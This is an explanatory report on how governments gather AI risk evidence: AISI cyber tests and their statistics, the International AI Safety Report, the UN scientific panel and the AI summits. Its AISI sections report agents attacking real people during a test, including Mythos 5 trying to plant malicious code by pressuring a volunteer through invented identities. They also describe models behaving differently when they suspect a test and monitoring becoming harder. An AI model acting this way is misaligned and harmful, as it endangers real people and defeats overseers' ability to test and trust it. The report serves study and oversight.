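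The other series have changed less clearly. In February 2026 AISI reported an automated technique for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended systems. This makes expert hours a weaker measure of safety, since an attacker who can automate the work needs less expert time. AISI's two biology posts of October 2026 did not update the comparison with PhD holders. In one, its staff tested whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from published descriptions. If they can, restricting access to the original tools may offer little protection.

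The Trends Report, citing outside data, put freely available models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. AISI's own hacking tests in July 2026 showed a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. After the first warning, defenders have about that long before anyone can download a similar model and remove its safeguards.

### The margin of error

AISI calculates the uncertainty of a score from the spread of results across tasks. It finds the share of attempts that succeeded on each task, then divides the standard deviation of those shares by the square root of the number of tasks.

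Suppose a model scores 50% on a set of 40 tasks because it always solves half of them and never solves the others. The standard deviation of its task scores is 0.5, and dividing that by √40 gives a standard error of 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 15 points either way, so the model's true average on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The margin would be smaller if the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on each task.

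By this standard, the rise from about 10% to 50% on apprentice-level puzzles is far too large to be chance, but a rise from 50% to 55% would mean little. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more reliable than their separate margins suggest, because both face the same mix of easy and hard tasks.

The hardest levels have the fewest tasks. The set of 70 puzzles that AISI used to compare models in July 2026 included 25 at apprentice level but only eight at expert level. With eight tasks and a score of 50%, the margin of error could be as wide as 35 points. Mythos Preview's 73% may rest on a few more puzzles, but it is still a rough figure. The results on the ranges are rougher. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 11% to 60%, so the newer version's six in ten could be partly luck. Its success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

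AISI is also running out of hard puzzles. Only six in the set would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, so an estimate that the best models can handle 14-hour tasks seems to exceed anything AISI has tested.

### Tests without defenders

More puzzles would make the averages more precise, but would not show how a model performs against a company that is defending itself. AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has got into the network. They have no security staff watching and lack defensive software that real companies often use, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The ranges therefore test some useful attack skills, but not whether a model can avoid being caught.

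AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can take over at least a small, weakly defended network on its own, once someone has given it a way in. AISI doesn't know whether the model could do the same to a well-defended network, and is building ranges with active defenders to find out.

The finding still matters because many organisations are small and weakly defended. It also supports the NCSC's ordinary advice, such as installing security updates promptly and controlling access. The result is much less informative about banks or intelligence agencies, and it is not evidence that AI can bring down a power grid.

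### The test that reached real people

In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's tests acted against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs. The testers were comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models. They had given the agents internet access, as was then usual, so that they would have the same tools as a human attacker. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July.

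In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure one of the project's volunteers to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that this outcome depended on human vigilance.

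Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such behaviour in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in one of its 35 runs. These rates should not be applied to ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the companies' filters and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In several runs it had also worded the task wrongly, so that the task appeared impossible to complete within the rules. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had all the instructions they needed.

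The problem seems to affect more than one company's models. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing, with monitoring during each test and tighter limits on internet access. The new limits make the tests less realistic, because a real attacker can use the whole internet, and AISI is trying to reduce this effect.

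### Models that suspect a test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". It matters little when AISI tests whether a model can hack, unless the model deliberately underperforms. It matters much more in tests of how a model will behave, because a model that recognises the test may behave differently than it would elsewhere, just as drivers slow down when they see a speed camera.

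In April 2026 the AI Security Institute found that neither Mythos Preview nor Anthropic's Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but said it could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

A model may suspect it is being tested without behaving differently. Anthropic has tried to measure how often the suspicion makes a difference. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, the company judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair,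 because the 43% figure alone doesn't show whether the model is safer or more dangerous than it looked.

The July incident suggests that a model can behave worse when it suspects a test, although people usually worry that it will behave better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

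Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. That seems right, because an agent that readily decides its victims are imaginary will sometimes be wrong, as Mythos 5 was in July. Good behaviour deserves less trust when the model suspects a test, because it may be behaving well only for that reason.

Testers can make their tests harder to recognise. The AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated a coding assistant at work inside an AI company, and models were much less likely to consider that they might be in a test than they were with an existing tool. But hiding a test is difficult. In another AISI experiment, an agent in an isolated environment worked out AISI's name, a staff member's identity and a timeline of some of AISI's research, even though staff had tried to conceal such clues.

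The other way to learn how a model behaves is to monitor it in use, often with a second AI model that reads the first one's actions and reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Governments may therefore have to rely more on pre-release tests while those tests are becoming less informative about behaviour.

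### Dependence on the companies

AISI's arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, and a company can release a model without showing it to AISI first. In September, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had done this for the first time. The public record therefore depends partly on decisions that companies make for their own reasons. Governments differ on whether they should have the legal power to require companies to submit models before release.

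A company also chooses which version of a model the testers get. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, but only the newer one completed both ranges. An official who reads that AISI has tested a model should therefore ask which version it tested and whether the public received that version with the same safeguards.

A tester that depends on developers' goodwill also has a reason to be tactful about them. The Trends Report anonymized its test results, so readers could not tell whose safeguards had failed in ten minutes. But AISI's report on the July incident named Anthropic and OpenAI and described in detail what their models had done, and both companies continued to work with AISI on the investigation.

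## Who writes the international scientific reports, and who stands behind them?

Few governments can test frontier models as AISI does. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise. Their officials rely on reviews of evidence gathered by others, which two international bodies now write. The 2023 Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report, and the UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel in 2025. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Neither group tests models itself, and governments do not approve the text of either report.

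### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Rishi Sunak, then the British Prime Minister, announced the report at the Bletchley summit, and his government commissioned Bengio to chair it. Each of the 30 countries invited to the summit could nominate one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, and the EU, the UN and later the OECD could do the same.

The panel advises the chair, who has "ultimate responsibility" for the report and makes the final decision, according to the UK government's notice on the panel and its procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The government asked contributors to work towards consensus and allowed the report to note dissenting views. It also required the reports to stay neutral on policy and make no policy recommendations. Under that rule, Bengio and his co-writers could state in 2026 that several layers of safeguards are more robust than one,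 but not that governments should require them.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. Then 24 senior advisers, the advisory panel, and reviewers from companies and civil society commented on a full draft. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, although the report assesses the risks of their products. Bengio and colleagues (2026) took up comments "where appropriate", so companies and governments could request changes but not require them.

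The arrangement relies heavily on Bengio, who has publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has dismissed such warnings as nonsense. Hinton is a senior adviser to the report, but LeCun is not. However, the contributors include two well-known sceptics from Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The second edition also concluded that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control, which suggests that Bengio is not using the report to alarm people.

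### The editions, and the missing American name

British officials planned two versions of the first report for 2024. The interim version came out in May, but the full one slipped to January 2025. Bengio's team then published two shorter updates, one in October 2025 on new capabilities and their risks, and one in November on safeguards and risk management. The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026.

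| Edition | Who nominated panel members | American nominee |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Saif Khan, Department of Commerce |
| First, January 2025 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Saif Khan |
| Second update, November 2025 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Abby Warren, Department of Commerce (on the list of July 2025) |
| Second, February 2026 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | None |

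Twenty-nine countries nominated someone for the 2026 edition. Four are in the Americas (Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico), three in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and nine in Asia and the Pacific (Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea). The other 13 are Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Only the United States had dropped out. The report and many accounts of it use the phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct only because it includes the three organisations.

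The United States left late; *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) still counted 30 countries in November 2025. According to Bengio, the United States gave feedback on earlier drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final version. The Department of Commerce did not explain why, so it is unclear whether officials objected to the content or to international projects in general.

A nomination commits a government to very little. The UK government expected panel members to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". But the members gave only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Some nominees do not work for their governments. China nominated an academic, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Japan nominated a Sony executive. A Chinese or Japanese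 minister could therefore reject any finding in the report without contradicting an official position. Similarly, the American withdrawal does not show that the US government disputes any particular finding.

### What the second edition found

| Subject | Finding | Confidence or disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations | Uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
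| Biological and chemical weapons | Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions | Hard to tell how far a lack of materials still stops attackers |
| Fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images | People already use AI for all of these | Well documented, but with little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is |
| Manipulation | AI text can change people's beliefs as well as human writing does | Shown in experiments; real use is documented but not widespread |
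| Loss of control | Current systems lack the capabilities to cause it | They are improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision |
| Employment | AI will likely automate many cognitive tasks | Economists disagree on whether new jobs will make up for lost ones |
| Progress to 2030 | Current trends are consistent with further improvement | Progress could slow, continue or speed up dramatically |

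Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence behind these findings as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. But they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that depend on future capabilities.

In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it is not evidence that a novice could succeed.

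The disagreement about jobs is partly about how fast AI will improve. An economist who expects models to remain unreliable at long tasks has reason to expect fewer job losses than one who expects them to work alone for days. In late 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Bengio and colleagues used four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, rather than a single forecast.

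### The UN's scientific panel

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN member states agreed to create a scientific panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the details. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they write one report, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and they can add briefs on particular themes. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, as co-chairs.

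The Assembly adopted this resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States could have objected, as it did to another text that same morning. It demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The UN then held an open call, which drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Secretary-General António Guterres chose 40 and submitted the list to the General Assembly on 12 February 2026.

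This time the United States asked for a vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". AP (2026) reported that she also criticised the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had picked the members. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

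Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one member, the Russian AI governance expert Andrei Neznamov, whom it accused of close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

Two Americans, the data-mining researcher Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer, sit on the panel despite their government's vote. They can serve because members do not represent their countries. For the same reason, readers cannot infer American policy from their names on the report. Readers also cannot assume that Kumar and Palmer accept every finding, because the panel claims only a "broad consensus" and does not expect members to endorse every point.

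### What the UN panel found

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report covers a much wider range of topics than the International AI Safety Report, including farming, schools, children's rights and minority languages as well as hacking and loss of control.

One of the panel's main conclusions is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that companies choose to share. The panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is standard.

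The panel also gave figures for how concentrated the industry is. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Mostly in the global South, 118 countries take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

The findings on language matter for official evaluations because models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, a machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A model that passes a safety test in English may therefore be dangerous elsewhere, often in the countries least able to test it.

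The panel sounds more worried about loss of control than Bengio's other report, the International AI Safety Report. The panel warned that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions. The International AI Safety Report emphasised that systems cannot yet cause a loss of control. Both can be true, since a system may be too weak to escape even if nobody knows how to control a stronger one. But a minister who read only the panel's summary might think the problem much more urgent than one who read only the report's.

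The panel listed questions it could not settle. For example, AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company pledges, and found little evidence on whether they work.

Some of the panel's reasoning is weak. Employment has fallen by about 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel treated this contrast as evidence that a country's institutions shape the outcome. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, and two separate studies can differ for many other reasons.

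The panel's report also shows signs of haste. Its summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the body gives the figure as roughly 60%, uses 1940 as the starting year and limits the claim to the United States.

UN officials have slightly oversold the report. The UN's page for it quotes Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill, whose office supports the panel, calling the findings "independently verified". The panel's job is to synthesise existing research, and reviewing published studies does not verify them as repeating the tests would.

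### The comparison with climate assessment

The usual model for a body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Scientists write its long assessments. Delegates from its member governments then review the summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists present, until nobody objects to any sentence. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the full report.

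The UK government named the IPCC as one inspiration for the principles behind the International AI Safety Report, but it did not adopt the IPCC's line-by-line approval. The UN General Assembly also left this out when it designed its own panel.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in choosing people | Each nominates one adviser | The Assembly appoints all 40 members | They nominate authors |
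| Final say on the text | The chair | The panel's members | Governments, for the summary |
| What a government accepts | No particular finding | No particular finding | Every line of the summary |
| Time between full reports | About a year | A year | Roughly five to seven years |

Government approval gives the IPCC's findings political force. It creates no legal duty, but a government that has agreed to a sentence cannot easily dispute it at the next climate negotiation. No government faces that constraint on AI. Even Britain, which commissioned the International AI Safety Report, could reject its conclusions without going back on an agreement.

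The IPCC also gives its terms fixed meanings, which helps governments know what they are agreeing to. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%. Bengio and colleagues attach no number to "likely" when they write in their summary that AI "will likely automate" many cognitive tasks.

Getting governments to approve a report takes time and sometimes means losing content. The final session takes only a week or two, but governments also have to review drafts beforehand. AISI estimates that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it would grow about 2.4-fold if negotiation delayed an AI report by six months. In 2014, governments removed an IPCC summary's charts that grouped emissions by countries' income. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read. Governments could easily have similar arguments over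 a chart of which countries own the world's AI computing power.

Consensus would also give every government a veto. Within a ten-day period, the United States declined to back the second edition of Bengio's report and voted against the UN panel's members. Under the IPCC's procedure, it could have delayed either summary indefinitely.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise while the UN was designing its panel. An Advisory Council would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve or amend it by a two-thirds majority, voting on each amendment separately. The Oxford group argued that this would encourage political support, and that an AI panel would deal with a broader range of issues than a traditional scientific body. The proposal would remove the single-country veto, but it would also let a large majority rewrite a scientific finding for political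 reasons, which seems worse than no approval at all.

The Assembly gave governments no vote on the text, but the panel's co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear member states' views. Governments can also influence the panel by appointing its members and deciding whether it continues when they review the Global Digital Compact, in the session that begins in September 2027. The panel's work also depends on donors, who so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation.

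Governments also restricted what the panel may study. The resolution excludes military uses of AI, so the first report does not discuss autonomous weapons or military chemical and biological risks. The exclusion prevents the panel from reaching any conclusions on these subjects, whereas line-by-line approval might only have softened them.

### Hosting, overlap and ageing evidence

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report and holds the copyright. Britain's AISI provided nine of the 14 people in the secretariat for the second edition, and the other five came from Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio works. A sceptical foreign official could fairly call the report a British project with international advisers, especially now that AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office.

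Britain replies that the arrangement is temporary. In January 2025 the UK government promised to provide the secretariat only until countries agreed on a "suitable long-term international home". Although the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) has since moved from the government's website to one of its own, AISI was still running much of the secretariat a year after that promise. The chair's control over the text is a better answer to the charge of British bias, but a future British government could still lose interest and withdraw the staff.

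Critics can complain that the two panels duplicate each other's work. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their second edition partly to avoid such overlap, leaving broader social effects to the UN. The division works for farming and minority languages, but both reports still cover hacking, deceptive models, the weaknesses of safety tests and loss of control.

The two reports also have people in common. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany advised Bengio's team and sit on the UN panel. Balaraman Ravindran, another UN panel member, was India's nominee to Bengio's advisory panel in July 2025, and Gill was the UN's. The UN report also cites the International AI Safety Report repeatedly, including for the claim that assurances of safety largely depend on developers' goodwill. Officials should therefore not count agreement between the two reports as two independent confirmations.

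The better defence of the UN panel is that it involves countries Britain did not invite to Bletchley. Russia and Iran have no nominees for the International AI Safety Report, but each has a citizen on the UN panel. Most developing countries also had no say in that report, while all of them could vote on the UN panel's members.

Both panels struggle to keep up with the technology. The second International AI Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025. In April 2026, two months after the report appeared, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's simulated corporate network. The UN panel reports that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs that same month with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

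Bengio's team publishes updates between editions for this reason. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* describes the aim as giving decision-makers "timely updates". The UN panel plans to revise its report during the year and issue thematic briefs. Updates work well for test scores, which researchers can produce in days, but they help less with employment or mental health, where a good study may take years and the models may change before it ends.

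Claims about what AI cannot do go out of date fastest. Claims about who owns the computing power or which languages models handle badly should last longer. Readers can still treat the test scores in an old edition as minimums. The UN panel recommended reading its own figures on AI research tasks as "a floor, not a ceiling", because models had improved since researchers published them.

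## What have international meetings done with the evidence?

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four international summits on AI, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. A scientific document came out shortly before each. The summit declarations are not legally binding, but diplomats negotiate the wording, so they are a fair guide to how much of the evidence governments would endorse together.

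After the Seoul summit, international meetings endorsed less and less, although the evidence was growing. The wording of their statements went from "catastrophic" harm in 2023 to "potential security aspects" in 2026.

| Summit | Scientific document beforehand | Words on the gravest risks | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | British discussion paper, October 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
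| Seoul, May 2024 | Interim International AI Safety Report | "severe risks"; "evade human oversight" | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris, February 2025 | First full edition, January 2025 | "risks of AI to information integrity" | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Second edition, February 2026 | "potential security aspects" | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, Britain and China |

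### Bletchley: a shared warning

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, clearly draws on the British discussion paper. Its definition of frontier AI is nearly the same, but adds narrow systems that could cause harm. The signatories also divided the danger into "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control", the two subjects Britain had chosen for the meeting.

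The Bletchley Declaration says the capabilities of the most advanced models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". It gives no likelihood or date for that harm, so the statement is not an estimate of risk. The participating countries were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and admitted that nobody fully understood what the models could do.

All 28 countries at the summit and the EU signed the declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. Agreement was easier because the declaration let governments classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so the United States and China could both sign without changing any law.

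A British minister told the UK Parliament that the summit had led to a "State of the Science" report under Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. Britain thus kept its promise to produce evidence, which is easier than keeping a promise to act on it.

### Seoul: what a dangerous model could do

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces its three documents. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a short declaration and an annex on safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement, which contains the specific language about danger. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign in Seoul, and the published texts do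 not make clear why.

In their Seoul statement, the ministers described two ways a model could pose "severe risks". It could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or it could "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. "Severe" is milder than the Bletchley statement's "catastrophic", but the Seoul statement is more useful because testers can measure abilities of this kind. AISI's uplift studies and self-copying tasks roughly measure them.

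The leaders also came closer than those at any other summit to promising to use the science. In the annex, they named the International AI Safety Report among the sources they meant to use to "guide and align" their policies, though only where they thought it appropriate. The Biden administration agreed to this for the United States, but less than two years later the Trump administration declined to back the report's second edition.

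The ministers' most testable promise concerned thresholds, meaning levels of capability beyond which a model would pose a severe risk without added safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described the countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had written, more cautiously, that they "plan to collaborate" on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition of" having proposals ready before the Paris summit.

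The Paris statement contains no thresholds and doesn't mention the work on them. Officials may have drafted proposals in private, but ministers had wanted shared thresholds in time for the meeting, and it produced none. Without a shared threshold, two governments can read the same test result and disagree about whether it requires any action.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made a parallel set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies. Nine were American, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu (China), which now trades as Z.ai. DeepSeek and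 Alibaba were not on the list. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

Each company agreed to do three things:

- publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models;
- set out when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it reduced them;
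- "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework and whether it contains thresholds. The third promise is much harder to check because each company sets its own thresholds, taking advice from its home government "as appropriate", and outsiders rarely learn when a company decides not to build a model.

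The second International AI Safety Report found that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which shows that publishing one has become normal among leading developers. The count doesn't measure how many companies kept their Seoul promises, because it includes revisions of older documents and most of 2025 came after the deadline. Measuring that would require recording when each framework appeared, whether its thresholds are precise enough to tell if a model has crossed them, and what the company did when a model came close to one.

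AISI argued in October 2026 that AI progress had outpaced several of the methods companies use to manage risk, so a company could fully keep its Seoul promise with a framework that no longer works well.

The UK government's announcement of the promises also doesn't mention any duty to let a public institute test a model before release, though foreign governments care about such testing. Anthropic therefore broke none of the announced promises when it released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI.

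Supporters knew at the time that the commitments had limits. Bengio welcomed them but told the UK government that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Yi Zeng, the Chinese academic who sits on Bengio's advisory panel, wanted companies and countries to make their thresholds compatible. Companies could also sign the same text with different risks in mind. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, praised the industry's growing attention to disinformation, data security and bias, which are not the dangers that the ministers described the next day.

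### Paris: the two refusals

France held the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India as co-chair. The first full International AI Safety Report had come out less than two weeks earlier.

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the final statement with a list of its signatories. The statement's priorities are access to AI, openness, innovation, jobs, the environment and international cooperation. The only risks it mentions are those to "information integrity", which is roughly whether people can trust what they read and see. The signatories commended the earlier summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They did not say which companies had met the deadline, which had just arrived.

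The Paris summit's statement does not mention the International AI Safety Report, although the report was already available. It does mention the UN's scientific panel, which did not yet exist. This may be because every UN member had already agreed to create the panel, whereas Britain had commissioned the report and most of the countries in Paris had played no part in it.

Fifty-eight countries signed, including China, India, Japan and most of Europe. (The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 61, which does not match the Canadian list.) The United States and Britain refused. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* reports that both found the text lacking in "operational clarity" and too weak on national security.

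Britain and the United States had different concerns. Britain said in a brief public explanation that the Paris statement did not go far enough on global governance or national security. Vice President JD Vance feared that governments would do too much about AI, and used his speech in Paris to warn against "excessive regulation", which he said could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned other leaders against working with "authoritarian regimes" on AI, when China was about to sign the statement.

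The signatories kept one promise that can be checked, their reaffirmed commitment to start the UN's scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. Both began work in 2026. The United States, which had not signed in Paris, then voted against the panel's members.

### New Delhi: everyone signs

India's summit in February 2026 was the first of the series to be held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The second International AI Safety Report had come out about two weeks earlier.

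Many more governments signed the New Delhi declaration than signed any earlier summit's declaration. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 signatories: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives the total as 91. The signatories include the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

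The declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its closest wording is that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The text supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and proposes no new regulation, which helps to explain why the United States could sign.

Britain's signature on the New Delhi text is harder to explain. Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, partly because the text was too weak on national security, and the New Delhi text is no stronger. Either Britain lowered its standard or it had other reasons for refusing in Paris. It may not have wanted to sign without the United States, though the British government did not give that as a reason.

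Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 26 are on the embassy's list (Nigeria and Türkiye are not). Nearly all the governments that warned of catastrophic harm in 2023 therefore accepted a text without the word "risk" in 2026, though none had withdrawn the earlier warning. A declaration mostly reflects what the host proposes and what the least willing signatory will accept, so the change in wording is poor evidence that any one government had stopped worrying. But a country looking for diplomatic support for its own safety rules will find more of it in the older texts.

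The most relevant commitment to check is the Trusted AI Commons, a planned collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice for making AI trustworthy. If it works, countries without their own testing institutes could use it to evaluate models. The signatories only "recognize" that it is being developed and set no deadline, so the test is whether evaluators in those countries use it.

### Was it right to widen the agenda?

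India, France and many lower-income countries wanted governments to treat access, jobs and development as seriously as catastrophe, and did not regard the new agenda as a retreat from safety. According to The Week, India broadened the discussion to include economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability. France's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* argued that people "do not want to be passive consumers" of AI and want a say in its design and governance. The French organisers had consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations, and wanted to move the discussion "from science fiction to reality".

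The slogans have a good argument behind them. Countries with almost no computing power of their own already face exclusion, while loss of control over AI is a possible future problem. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build frontier models, so a threshold that only those companies can cross is of little use to the government of Senegal or Bangladesh. Such a government needs to know whether it can afford computing power and whether models work in its people's languages.

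Widening the agenda also brought in countries that had no say at Bletchley. Only three African states signed there, compared with 12 on the New Delhi list. Other countries can easily dismiss a warning from 28 governments, most of them rich. Some of what the supporters wanted would also improve safety directly. For example, money for local experts would help more governments test models in their own languages.

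Critics reply that the summits dropped safety, the one subject that required international meetings. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the summit "pivoted to boosterism" when it was meant to build consensus on the safety and security of frontier AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes a "clear move away from governance and safety" towards innovation and national champions. Safety and ethics researchers have responded by organising their own events around the summits, such as AI Safety Connect, but they cannot negotiate a declaration there.

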